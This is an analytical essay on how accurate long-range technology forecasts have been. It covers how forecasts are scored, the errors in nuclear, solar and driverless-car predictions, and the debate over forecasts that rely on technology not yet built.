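Predicting when a technology will be widely used should be harder than predicting when it will first work, because the forecaster must also estimate how long it will take to spread. There is little direct evidence for this, because most people who score forecasts have avoided scoring them by adoption. Kott and Perconti avoided it deliberately, arguing that adoption depends on market and competitive conditions as well as a technology's maturity, and that armies may not field a working weapon until they need it. Their approach is sensible for judging research planning, but market conditions are a large part of what a forecaster of planet-wide deployment has to predict.

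Topics in Japan's Delphi surveys predict that a technology will be developed, be put into practical use, or become widespread. According to 未来工学研究所's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), topics about widespread use are hard to score because they depend on social conditions, and panels often call them partly realised. Between the first and fifth surveys, the share of topics about widespread use rose from 19% to 27%, while the share of topics fully realised about twenty years after the survey fell from 28% to 10%.

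The extra topics about widespread use can explain at most eight points of that eighteen-point fall. The dates the experts forecast may explain more of it. They expected about a quarter of the topics within roughly ten years in the first survey, but fewer than 2% in the fifth, so the later topics had less time after their expected dates to be achieved before the panels scored them.

Newer Japanese surveys ask for two dates, one for when a technology works and one for when it is realised in society. *科学技術が広げる未来社会の可能性と選択肢* (2020), published by Japan's science ministry, MEXT, lists several of these pairs. It gives 2036 and 2039 for artificial photosynthesis that turns carbon dioxide into fuel with 20% efficiency, and 2026 and 2029 for unmanned factories, shops, warehouses and home delivery, made possible by the widespread use of robots. The gaps in the list are two or three years. If "realised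 in society" means wide use, that is far too short, since a typical technology in Gross and colleagues' sample took 18 years to go from its first sale to a fifth of its peak. The phrase may mean only that people can buy the product.

Experts seem to forecast later dates for social use when they reconsider. In Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, asking the same people a second time changed the median date for about a fifth of topics, usually making it two or three years later. The changes were most common for social use and for distant dates.

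Some technologies work but people do not want them. Kay gives automated grocery stores as an example from Kahn and Wiener's list. Japan's panels gave technical difficulty as the most common reason for failure, but cost was also a major obstacle in energy and transport, and sometimes the largest.

TechCast provides the main evidence that long-range forecasts can be accurate. Its forecasts are explicitly about adoption, and an average error of three years or less on a ten-year horizon is good. But TechCast scored itself, apparently by asking experts whether a technology had reached 30% adoption, and it covered only industrialised countries. The average may also exclude technologies that never reached 30%, because they have no arrival date to compare with the forecast.

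### How scoring changes the result

In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reviewed the systematic studies of forecasts at least ten years ahead, including those by Albright, Fye and Kott. It found serious limitations in all of them, though it considered Albright's scoring method reasonable.

Vague wording is the most obvious problem. New Space Economy gives the example "robotics will become more important", which almost any later event would confirm. Scorers usually discard such statements, as Kott and Perconti did with "growing role of information", so they end up scoring the more careful forecasters. The remaining forecasts can still be hard to interpret. Kott and Perconti's experts had to guess which features a writer had in mind twenty or thirty years earlier, and their guesses sometimes differed.

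The 81 military forecasts have an average score of 76%, but their success rate depends on whether partial credit counts. It is 81% if a score of 0.5 counts as a success and 73% if it does not. Seven experts scored the forecast that combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, for example, and six gave it exactly 0.5. The success rate rises to 89% if a forecast only had to point to a promising area of research.

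Japan's panels sometimes judged forecasts very generously. In 2009 they decided that an AI technology imitating the brain's thought processes, which experts had predicted for 2017, was already partly realised. They could also be strict. In 1987 forecasters predicted that electronic newspapers sent by satellite or terrestrial broadcast would be in wide use by 2001. The panel marked this unrealised because of low demand, although by then millions of people were reading newspapers on the internet. A yes-or-no score cannot show that the forecasters were right about electronic newspapers but wrong about how they would reach people.

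Scores for individual futurists vary even more. On his blog Andy Hinesight, the futurist Andy Hines puts the success rate for himself and his colleagues at about 67%. He reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed to have been exactly right 78% of the time and wrong 3%. The software engineer Dan Luu reviewed well-known futurists in 2022 and put Kurzweil's success rate at about 7%. Kurzweil and Luu probably scored different lists of predictions, but Luu was also much stricter about what counted as correct.

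The choice of forecasts also affects measured accuracy. Kott and Perconti often took statements that a technology was possible if research went well and rewrote them as unconditional predictions that it would exist. Their list contains contradictory forecasts too. One writer said there would be no laser weapons on ground vehicles or aircraft by 2020, while two others expected an aircraft to carry a laser able to destroy another aircraft, so at least one forecast was bound to be right.

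Famous predictions are an even riskier sample, because people remember the writers who got something right. For instance, journalists praised Isaac Asimov's 1964 essay about life in 2014, but Kott and Perconti knew of no one who had scored it systematically. Japan's surveys largely avoid this problem, because the panels work from a complete list written in advance. NISTEP made the questionable choice to include topics due after 1996 only if they had already come true. This hardly mattered, because the table of predicted dates shows almost the same rates when only topics due by 1995 are counted.

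No scoring method covers technologies that forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti call this a more profound limitation than any of their scoring difficulties, since an army can lose a war to a weapon it did not expect. 岸本 and 富澤 (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched the roughly 10,000 topics in the twelve Japanese surveys for the words "AI" and "artificial intelligence". They found 13 topics in 1987, 14 in 1992, one in 2005, none in 2010, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. The 2010 survey looked thirty years ahead, and the deep-learning boom began about two years later, but scoring the survey's topics would not reveal the omission.

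Scorers also rarely measure how hard a forecast was. Bauman counts the availability of oral contraceptives among RAND's successes, but American women had been able to buy the pill since 1960, four years before the study.

### The case for a respectable record

Kott and Perconti maintain that these results are good. Their 2025 paper for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, again puts the accuracy of military forecasts at 76% or better and recommends them for planning research. Parente and Anderson-Parente's 13 correct predictions out of 18 also look better than luck, since someone tossing a coin for each would do that well only about 5% of the time. Yokoo regards the 70% realisation rate for Japan's first five surveys as a sign of reliability, because the lists included deliberately challenging topics and some that were incompatible with each other.

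Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, came to a similar view about individual futurists after commissioning the research firm Arb Research in 2022 to score predictions by three science-fiction writers, Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He was impressed by Asimov and unimpressed by Heinlein, and concluded that the track record of futurists seemed fine. Luu's review is less encouraging, because most of the famous futurists he scored were right about one time in ten or less.

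Others argue that accuracy is the wrong standard. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) points out that nobody can know in advance whether a forecast is accurate, and that an inaccurate forecast can still succeed if it helps people make decisions. This is a fair defence of a list that guides research spending. An army that needs twenty years to develop a weapon benefits from knowing that drones deserve money, even if the forecast is wrong about the year. But a power company deciding whether to build a plant that will run until 2060 needs to know when a competitor will arrive and how much of the market it will take. The scored record on such questions consists mainly of the 14% figure from Fye and colleagues and TechCast's self-assessment.

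## Why were forecasts wrong for nuclear power, solar power and driverless cars?

Forecasters overestimated nuclear power because they expected electricity demand to keep growing fast and had little idea what reactors would cost. They underestimated solar power because they assumed that government policy would barely change and that prices would fall slowly. Car companies saw driverless cars perform well in demonstrations and concluded that a finished product was close.

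Two international agencies forecast far too much nuclear power and far too little solar power. In 2000 the world had about a tenth of the nuclear capacity that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, had forecast in 1974. In 2015 companies installed at least ten times as much solar capacity as the International Energy Agency (IEA), a separate organisation, had projected five years earlier.

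### Nuclear power

In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power, expected American reactors to reach 40 GW of capacity by 1980. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* lists the later forecasts for 1980.

| Forecast made in | 1962 | 1964 | 1966 | 1967 | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capacity expected in 1980 (GW) | 40 | 75 | 95 | 145 | 150 | 151 | 132 | 102 |

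The United States and Canada together had 56 GW in 1980, so the oldest forecast came closest. The 1974 forecast was nearly twice the actual figure, even though it was made only six years ahead and forecasts usually improve as the date approaches.

Forecasts for nuclear power rose in the 1960s because utilities had started to buy reactors in bulk. Between 1965 and 1973 they ordered an average of 23 a year. General Electric and Westinghouse sold several plants at fixed prices and lost money on them, so those prices were a poor guide to what a reactor cost to build. As late as 1970, complete cost figures existed for only five plants of 500 megawatts or more, and nobody published a statistical analysis of reactor costs until 1974.

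That year the AEC and the IAEA both forecast the capacity of the whole world. The IAEA later published the actual figures.

| Year | AEC forecast, range (GW) | IAEA forecast, most likely (GW) | Actual (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 198–269 | 255 | 134 |
| 1985 | 521–695 | 663 | 247 |
| 1990 | 1,050–1,475 | 1,350 | 319 |
| 2000 | 2,450–3,950 | 3,600 | 350 |

The IAEA also gave a maximum of 5,300 GW for 2000. The AEC expected 850 to 1,400 GW in the United States alone, but all of North America actually had 106 GW that year. The US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) reported that the AEC's successor cut the low figure from 850 to 625 GW within about a year, which was still roughly six times too high.

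The forecasters had already assumed that growth in nuclear capacity would slow by more than half. World capacity grew by about 36% a year between 1970 and 1975, and nuclear output grew by 24% a year over the 1970s, according to the IAEA. Reaching the forecast 3,600 GW in 2000 from 92 GW in 1975 required growth of only 16% a year, but capacity grew by 5.5% a year.

Slower growth in electricity demand explains part of the gap. Goodman and Krymm describe a "firm belief" before the oil crisis that electricity use in industrial countries would keep growing by 7–8% a year for the rest of the century. At 7% a year, use grows more than fivefold in 25 years, but in North America it grew 1.7-fold between 1980 and 2005, or 2.1% a year.

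The IAEA forecast 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000, close to 40% of the world's generating capacity, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW. The actual total was 3,165 GW, and the nuclear share was 11%. The tenfold error therefore combines a power system about 2.8 times smaller than expected with a nuclear share about 3.6 times smaller. The two are connected, because when demand stalls, utilities have little reason to build new plants, and this reduces the output of a technology whose plants are mostly unbuilt more than that of coal stations already running.

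The argument for a 40% share was based on the low cost of nuclear fuel. Goodman and Krymm calculated that even if the price of uranium ore tripled and the cost of enrichment doubled, nuclear fuel would cost 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 1.6 cents for oil. They expected this saving to repay the extra cost of building a reactor within three or four years. The fuel figures were reasonable, but construction costs rose far beyond what the calculation assumed. Reactors that American utilities began building between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times the first estimates, after adjusting for inflation.

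Construction also slowed down. American reactors finished in the early 1970s had taken about six years to build, while many finished in the mid-1980s had taken more than ten. Safety rules changed during construction, especially after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, and builders had to redo finished work. Utilities borrowed to build the reactors, and interest rates around 1980 were very high, so each year of delay was expensive.

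How much regulation contributed to the cost increase is still disputed. Costs also rose in France, though by much less, where a single state-owned utility used standard designs. Poor management and the jump to much larger reactors before anyone had experience with the smaller ones probably contributed too.

Slow growth in demand and rising costs made each other worse. A utility with spare capacity would postpone a half-built reactor, and the added interest raised its cost and made finishing it harder to justify. IAEA Bulletin (1989) attributes the cancellations and delays in industrial countries to slower growth in electricity use. The number of reactors under construction worldwide fell from 230 in 1980 to 73 in 1990 and 27 in 2005. In North America it fell from 94 to none.

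Readers in 1975 had two good reasons to doubt the IAEA's forecast. The IAEA expected the world to add about 2,250 GW of nuclear capacity in the 1990s, or some 225 large reactors a year, but in 1975 the world had only about 200 reactors in total. In the busiest five years that followed, 1980 to 1985, the number in operation rose by 24 a year. The IAEA also expected 856 GW to come from fast breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use and which no utility had yet run commercially. In 2000 the world had less than 1 GW of them.

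Goodman and Krymm wrote that forecasts of nuclear power had become "a function of the optimism of the forecaster", and they listed financing, licensing and public opinion as constraints that nobody could quantify. They still published 3,600 GW as their reference case, presumably because unquantified constraints are hard to include in a projection.

The IAEA continued to make projections and later checked them. In 1985 it projected 502 to 702 GW for 2000, and even the low figure was more than 40% too high. In 1990 it projected 450 to 528 GW for 2005, when actual capacity was 368 GW. By 2000 its experts had become so cautious that their low projection for 2020 had world nuclear capacity falling to 300 GW. According to Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections*, capacity was 377 GW at the end of 2024, about a tenth of what the agency had originally expected for 2000.

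### Solar power

The IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook*, which many governments and climate modellers use as their reference, underestimated solar power for about twenty years. *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), from Greenpeace's news site Unearthed, reports that the outlooks of 2002 to 2010 forecast 1 to 5 GW of added solar capacity in 2015. The actual figure was 50 GW.

An apparently moderate error in a growth rate compounds into a huge error in capacity. Creutzig (2017), in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, found that the IEA had expected solar capacity to grow by 16–32% a year between 1998 and 2010, but it grew by 38% on average. At 19% a year, which is within the IEA's range, capacity multiplies almost sixfold in a decade, while at 38% it multiplies 25-fold. Even Greenpeace, which had reason to be optimistic, guessed too low in its scenarios of 2007 to 2010.

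Later outlooks started from the higher level that solar had reached by then and again projected little or no growth in yearly sales.

| IEA publication | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Outlooks of 2002–2010 | 1–5 GW added in 2015 | 50 GW |
| Outlook of 2018, main scenario | Yearly additions fall to about 90 GW by 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| Outlook of 2025, current policies | 540 GW a year on average to 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |
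| Renewables report of 2026 | 3,600 GW added in 2026–2031 | – |

The 2018 row comes from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The 605 GW figure is the IEA's own count, reported in pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). The underestimates have been so persistent that there is now a book about them (Hannam, *"Reality keeps surprising the IEA" when it comes to global solar growth*, 2026).

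The IEA defended its caution in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, written soon after the 2018 outlook. Yearly additions of solar capacity had grown by 27% a year over five years and reached 97 GW in 2017. If that growth continued, they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030, six times the capacity of all power stations built in 2015. The policy goals of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India together required only about 70 GW a year. Even a scenario with strong climate policy needed only about 120 GW a year there.

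The IEA also argued that falling costs would not be enough to keep solar power growing. Solar panels all produce at midday, so each additional one earns less once a country has many of them. Yearly additions of wind power had dropped from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017 even though its costs kept falling. The IEA concluded that without stronger policies, the solar market "may stagnate or decline".

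The simple trend was much closer. Growth of 27% a year from 97 GW gives 656 GW in 2025, only 8% more than the actual 605. China, the European Union, India and the United States alone added 528 GW that year. At first, though, the trend was far too high. It projected 200 GW for 2020, when companies added about 140, and the IEA's argument would have looked sensible that year. Growth then accelerated enough to make up most of the difference.

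#### "Not a forecast"

Unearthed reports that when critics point out these misses, the IEA replies that its scenarios show where current policies lead and are not predictions. The IAEA likewise calls its nuclear projections a range of plausible developments, not forecasts.

The reply has some merit, because a government that wants to know what its present laws will achieve needs a scenario in which they stay the same. But a blog post, *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, points out that the IEA's main scenario assumed governments would renew their policies when they expired. If policy stays roughly constant and panels keep getting cheaper, demand should rise each year, so a market that grows quickly and then goes flat is odd even under the scenario's own assumptions.

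Policy also responds to cost. According to the IEA's own article, China set a 2020 solar target of 1.8 GW in 2008. By the end of 2016 the target was 105 GW, and officials were discussing 210 GW. As panels became cheaper, the government could afford to raise its target, and the extra demand made panels cheaper still. Analysts who assume policy will stay at today's level leave out the effect of falling costs on policy.

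People use the IEA's scenarios as forecasts, whatever the agency calls them. According to pv magazine, a study of every outlook from 1993 to 2022 found that the projections were largely accurate for total energy demand, which changes slowly, but far too low for solar power, which was small and growing fast.

#### The cost models

Forecasts of solar deployment relied on projections of its cost. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of a solar installation would fall between 2010 and 2020. They came from nine teams whose models of the economy, energy system and climate inform the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year.

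A solar installation that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 ten years later at the average projected rate of decline, and at least $54 at the fastest. It actually cost about $20. The projections covered almost three thousand combinations of assumptions, but all of them underestimated the fall in cost, so their spread was a very poor guide to the real uncertainty.

Most of the teams used experience curves, but the limits they added led them astray. Their models choose the cheapest mix of energy sources, often with perfect knowledge of future prices. If solar power gets cheaper as more of it is built, the cheapest plan is to build enormous amounts immediately. To prevent this, modellers set a maximum speed of deployment and a floor below which the price could not fall. Some limit is reasonable, because factories and grids take time to build, but the modellers chose the numbers by judgement,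 and real prices repeatedly fell below the floors. Way and colleagues found no evidence that a floor exists.

Their alternative is to apply the experience curve with error bars that reflect how erratic each technology's costs have been. Earlier researchers had tested this method on 50 technologies by making about 6,000 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, using only the data available at the time. The errors were about as large as the method predicted. A 2010 forecast of 2020 solar costs that used a simpler experience curve was also far more accurate than any model projection of the time.

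This is good evidence about costs, but it does not show when a technology will be deployed. In their tests on solar and wind power, Way and colleagues used the amounts that companies later built, which a forecaster would not have known.

The newest IEA forecast looks like the old ones. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports 3,600 GW of additions from 2026 to 2031, an average of 600 GW a year, which is almost exactly the 2025 level. If additions kept growing at 12% a year, as they did in 2025, the total would be about 5,500 GW.

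The IEA's forecast for solar power may be right this time. Every S-curve levels off at some point, so a forecaster who predicts that every year will eventually be correct. *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (pv magazine USA, 2025) reports that the agency lowered its forecast because of policy changes in China and the United States, and adds that grids are struggling to absorb midday power. China accounted for 61% of the world's additions in 2025, so one government's decision could flatten the curve.

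### Driverless cars

Car companies and their rivals in Silicon Valley gave dates freely between 2015 and 2017.

| Who and when | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride service by 2021 | Closed its driverless venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in driverless cars within five years | Human drivers still gave nearly all of them |
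| Tesla, October 2016 | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed the date; opened a small taxi service in Texas in 2025 with an employee in each car |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise sold driverless rides from 2022; GM stopped funding them in 2024 |

The promises about driverless cars mixed two different events, the first commercial service and widespread use. Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, so an industry forecast of "some driverless taxis around 2020" would have been correct. That was eleven years after Google's project began, compared with a median of 18 years from prototype to first sale in Gross and colleagues' sample. Lyft promised much wider use, with driverless cars providing a majority of rides.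 Uber alone arranged over 30 million trips and deliveries a day in 2024. In late 2026 Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, about 0.2% of Uber's 2024 rate.

#### Why a demonstration proves so little

Good demonstrations of automated driving came long before the promises of driverless cars. In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a trip of about 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers worked the pedals. A person had to steer for the other 2%, about fifty miles.

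Suppose a driverless car needs human help once every 1,000 miles. A 20-mile demonstration will go perfectly 98% of the time and convince the passengers that the car works. But a service that uses the same car for half a million rides a week, averaging five miles each, will need human help 2,500 times a week. A situation that arises once every 100,000 miles, which an ordinary American driver meets about every seven years, will come up 25 times a week.

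Proving safety takes even more driving. If dangerous failures happen at random at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than $r$, a company has to drive until that chance falls to 5%:

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

Americans die on the road at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so showing that driverless cars match that rate would take 250 million miles without a death. Google's cars had driven about 2 million miles by late 2016. Companies can learn a good deal from minor collisions and simulations, which are far more plentiful, but at the time of the promises nobody had anything close to direct evidence on deaths, the most important outcome.

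Google's public reports to the state of California gave about one takeover by a test driver per 1,250 miles for 2015, one per 5,100 for 2016 and one per 5,600 for 2017. The distance between takeovers rose about fourfold from 2015 to 2016, which would have encouraged anyone extending the trend, but only about 10% from 2016 to 2017. The figures are rough, because each company decides which takeovers to report and most takeovers did not prevent a crash.

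Rare situations are also varied, so preparing driverless cars for them is slow. Correcting the software for a mattress in the road does little to help it handle a flooded underpass or a firefighter waving cars onto the pavement. Every car in a fleet also runs the same software, so they all tend to make the same mistake, whereas a sign that one human driver misreads is usually read correctly by others.

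#### What happened on the freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from freeways, finding that they "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a section of Highway 101 that was closed for construction, and that on another highway a Waymo car tried to pass patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

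According to Waymo, the cars at the construction site caused no injuries or collisions. Both incidents involved situations that demonstrations leave out. Workers move construction closures from night to night, so a closure may not be on any map. A police traffic break has no sign or signal, and drivers recognise it because they understand what the officers are trying to do. A driverless car that can't interpret the situation can stop and wait on a city street, but stopping on a freeway is dangerous.

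California acted because the errors kept recurring. Waymo had already taken corrective measures after its cars entered construction zones, and Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the company's second halt to freeway rides in the state in 2026. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere but kept its cars running on city streets. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered freeway rides in only five of its operating areas.

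In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that driverless taxis had also blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. A single incident in one city stopped the whole company, so the reliability a taxi fleet needs depends on how much the regulator will tolerate as well as on the fleet's average safety.

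The roboticist Rodney Brooks was among those who expected driverless cars to be delayed. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions in response to hype about driverless cars and other subjects (Brooks, 2022, *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*). He was right that the companies' dates were too early. But he also expected no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in a major American city before 2032, and Waymo was selling a very similar service in San Francisco by 2024. Brooks doubts that it fully counts while remote staff help the cars, and he says the rate of human intervention will be the measure that matters most (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*). That is a sensible measure, although passengers may not care whether remote staff help the cars.

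### Could anyone have known the direction of the error?

The three technologies differ in ways that forecasters could have seen at the time.

| | Nuclear power | Solar power | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of one unit | About 1 GW; billions of dollars | About half a kilowatt; a few hundred dollars at most | One car, but each city needs its own testing |
| Cost trend | Rising | Falling about 15% a year in 2010–2020 | Sensors cheaper; full cost of a ride not public |
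| Reliability needed before use | Very high | Low, since a broken panel only loses its own output | Very high, including in rare situations |
| Error | About 10 times too high for 2000 | At least 10 times too low for 2015 | Widespread use forecast for about 2021, still far off in 2026 |

Manufacturers learn faster from small products than from large ones. Companies added 605 GW of solar power in 2025, which amounts to more than a billion panels, while the world had only 441 reactors running in 2005, after half a century of nuclear power. A panel factory can find out within weeks whether a new process works, but a reactor builder has to wait most of a decade. A utility that orders ten reactors before then repeats any mistake in all of them.

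Cost trends distinguished solar power from nuclear power, but growth rates did not. Way and colleagues note that solar and wind power have recently grown about as fast as nuclear power did in the 1970s. A forecaster who knew only how many gigawatts were built each year would have expected nuclear power in 1975 and solar power in 2010 to do equally well. However, solar power had been getting cheaper since its first commercial use in 1958, while reactors were getting more expensive.

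Anyone could find that information in 2010, but not in 1967, when nobody had reliable costs for large reactors. Even in 1975, the first analyses were only a year old. The solar error was therefore more avoidable than the nuclear one, at least in its early stages.

Revisions that all go the same way are another clue that forecasts are biased, since new information should raise unbiased forecasts about as often as it lowers them. The IEA had to raise its solar forecasts year after year, and the IAEA's nuclear projections of 1980, 1982, 1984, 1986 and 1987 were each lower than the one before. Either agency could have noticed the pattern and corrected for it. But a forecaster who made the same correction for American nuclear power in 1970, after eight years of upward revisions, would have raised a forecast that was already almost three times too high.

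It also helps to ask who gains from a forecast. The AEC had a duty to promote nuclear power, and car companies were competing for investors and engineers, so a sceptical reader in 1974 or 2016 could have guessed the direction of their bias. This works less well for solar power. The IEA had no obvious reason to underestimate it, and Greenpeace, which supported it, underestimated it too.

Small units and falling costs do not reliably predict fast deployment either. Features that fit three well-known failures are easy to find after the event, but other cases do not fit them. France built large reactors quickly, and Covid-19 vaccines reached half the world's people within a year even though they had to meet a very high safety standard before use.

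Even someone who had correctly guessed whether each forecast was too high or too low would have had trouble guessing by how much. Cutting the IAEA's 1974 nuclear forecast in half, a drastic correction by the standards of the time, would still have left it five times too high. Tripling the IEA's highest solar projection for 2015 would have given 15 GW, less than a third of what companies installed.

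## Does a forecast fail if it relies on technology not yet built?

A forecast does not fail simply because it relies on technology that nobody has built at full size, but its date becomes conditional. The forecaster also has to estimate whether the technology will work, when it will be on sale, and how many planned projects companies will finish. Forecasters who skip these estimates tend to name a date that is too early. In carbon capture and green hydrogen, two young technologies for which companies' plans are well documented, only a small part of the announced capacity arrived on time or at all.

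### The objection

The IAEA's 1974 forecast of nuclear capacity in 2000 was about eight times too high for ordinary reactors, which were already on sale, and more than 800 times too high for fast breeder reactors, which no utility had yet run commercially.

Critics of such forecasts see the error about breeders as a different kind of mistake. Forecasters in 1974 could look up orders, prices and construction times for ordinary reactors. Those numbers do not exist for a prototype, so a forecaster has to take them from older technologies, usually ones that succeeded, which leaves out the chance of failure. The possible errors are also lopsided, because a new machine may reach the market a few years earlier than expected but may also come decades late or never.

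The historical record gives the critics some support, since even successful technologies have rarely gone from first prototype to wide use within twenty years. Many forecasts also depend on several new technologies at once, and any one of them could delay the rest.

### The IEA's net-zero pathway

The best-known target of this criticism is *Net Zero by 2050*, a scenario that the IEA published in May 2021. It starts from a world energy system that adds no CO₂ to the air in 2050 and works back to the steps required. Almost half of its emissions cuts in 2050 come from technologies that were still prototypes or demonstration projects in 2021. Common Dreams (2021) reported that campaigners welcomed the IEA's call to stop investing in fossil fuels but were unhappy that the plan relied on "nonexistent" technology after 2030. A few days earlier, John Kerry, then the US climate envoy, had told the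 BBC that half of the cuts would come from technologies "we don't yet have". According to Grist, his remark restarted a long argument among people who want fast climate action.

Engineers had built at least a small working version of everything in the IEA's category, so "nonexistent" is too strong. But the IEA assumed that these machines would go on sale very soon. Its June 2022 note, *The need for net zero demonstration projects*, lists the dates.

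| Stage of development | Examples | On the market in the pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Carbon capture at cement works | By 2024 |
| Large prototype | Steel made with hydrogen, machines that capture CO₂ from the air | By 2026 |
| Small prototype | Solid-state batteries, cooling without refrigerants | Mostly by 2030 |

The same note acknowledges that new technologies would have to go from first prototype to market 20% faster, on average, than the quickest energy technologies of the past, and about 40% faster than solar power did. This is a very demanding assumption, because the typical new technology would have to beat the old record. Solar power took 37 years to get from prototype to market, by Gross and colleagues' dates. Cutting that by 40% leaves 22 years, so a technology on sale in 2030 would need a first prototype from about 2008. The IEA may date solar power differently,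 but a small prototype from 2020 would be far behind schedule on any similar count.

Heidelberg Materials opened the first full-scale carbon capture plant at a cement works in Brevik, Norway, in June 2025. It missed the first deadline by only about a year, but one plant is not enough to establish a market.

How much a forecast relies on unfinished technology also depends on how far ahead it looks. According to the IEA's note, technologies already on sale could provide nearly all the cuts the pathway needs by 2030. Reliance on prototypes grows after that. *Innovation needs in the Sustainable Development Scenario* shows the same pattern in an earlier IEA scenario, which has a slower transition that runs to 2070. Almost 35% of that scenario's total cuts come from prototypes and demonstration projects, another 40% from technologies not yet sold to a mass market, and about a quarter from products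 that were already common.

In the IEA's *Net Zero Roadmap* (2023), the share of 2050 emissions reductions that depend on technologies not yet on the market fell from almost half to around 35%. Part of the drop came from technical progress, for example in new battery chemistries. The rest came from the IEA relying more on solar panels and electric vehicles, which were selling faster than expected, and less on hydrogen and carbon capture, which had developed more slowly than it had assumed in 2021.

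Later revisions reduced the IEA's reliance on some unfinished technologies, but years of high emissions increased its reliance on others. In the 2025 version, the IEA's *Acting now to limit overshoot*, the world warms by about 1.65 °C before cooling back to 1.5 °C by 2100, which requires removing CO₂ from the air. Carbon Brief's *IEA*, an article about that year's outlook, quotes the IEA describing the removal technologies as "currently unproven at large scale".

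### An earlier dispute about "existing technology"

Scientists were already debating this question about the climate in 2002, when Hoffert, Caldeira and Benford, with fifteen colleagues, argued in *Science* that every known way of replacing fossil fuels had "severe deficiencies" and that the world needed intensive research to create better ones. The world was using about 12 terawatts (TW, a thousand GW) of power, 85% of it from fossil fuels. They calculated that keeping CO₂ below twice its pre-industrial level would take about 15 TW of emission-free power by the middle of the century, and that a stricter limit would take 25 TW.

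Rutgers' *World Energy Analysis for Stabilizing Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* summarises the reasons for pessimism. Supplying 10 TW from solar power would require about 221,000 km² of panels, a square 470 km on each side, but companies installed 3 km² between 1982 and 1998. Known uranium could supply between 60 and 300 terawatt-years, so at 10 TW it would run out in 6 to 30 years unless utilities used breeder reactors.

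In the MIT News press release *Aggressive energy research needed to curb global warming*, Hoffert, a physicist at New York University, said the required technologies "simply don't exist, either operationally or as pilot projects". His co-author Howard Herzog said in the same release that carbon capture technology did exist, but that nobody would adopt it without an economic incentive. They were using "exist" in different senses. Herzog meant that engineers knew how to build the equipment, while Hoffert meant that nobody had a system able to supply several times the world's current power.

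Pacala and Socolow replied in *Stabilization Wedges* (2004) that people could solve the climate problem for the next fifty years by "scaling up what we already know how to do". Their goal was to hold emissions at the 2004 level of 7 billion tonnes of carbon a year until 2054, when on past trends they would reach 14 billion. They divided the difference into seven equal "wedges", each an activity that starts at zero and avoids 1 billion tonnes a year by the end. They listed fifteen ways to produce a wedge, all already in industrial use somewhere. None could do even half of the job alone, but the world could leave out several and still succeed. In a talk also titled *Stabilization Wedges*, given at a United Nations climate meeting that December, Socolow (2004) concluded that a lack of technological readiness was no excuse for inaction.

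The two sides partly agreed. Pacala and Socolow accepted that emissions would have to fall steeply after 2054 and that this would take revolutionary technology, with research starting immediately. Hoffert (2006), in *An Energy Revolution for the Greenhouse Century*, called for research on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, but also for prompt use of the efficient and renewable technologies already on sale. He calculated that a new power source would have to grow 20 to 60 times as fast as nuclear power had, but thought this was "not impossible". The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) described a third position, whose supporters accepted that existing technology was sufficient and thought the real question was how much money using it would divert from health care, education and other goals.

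More than twenty years later, it is possible to check how four of Pacala and Socolow's options have done.

| Option | In 2004 | Needed by 2054 for one wedge | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
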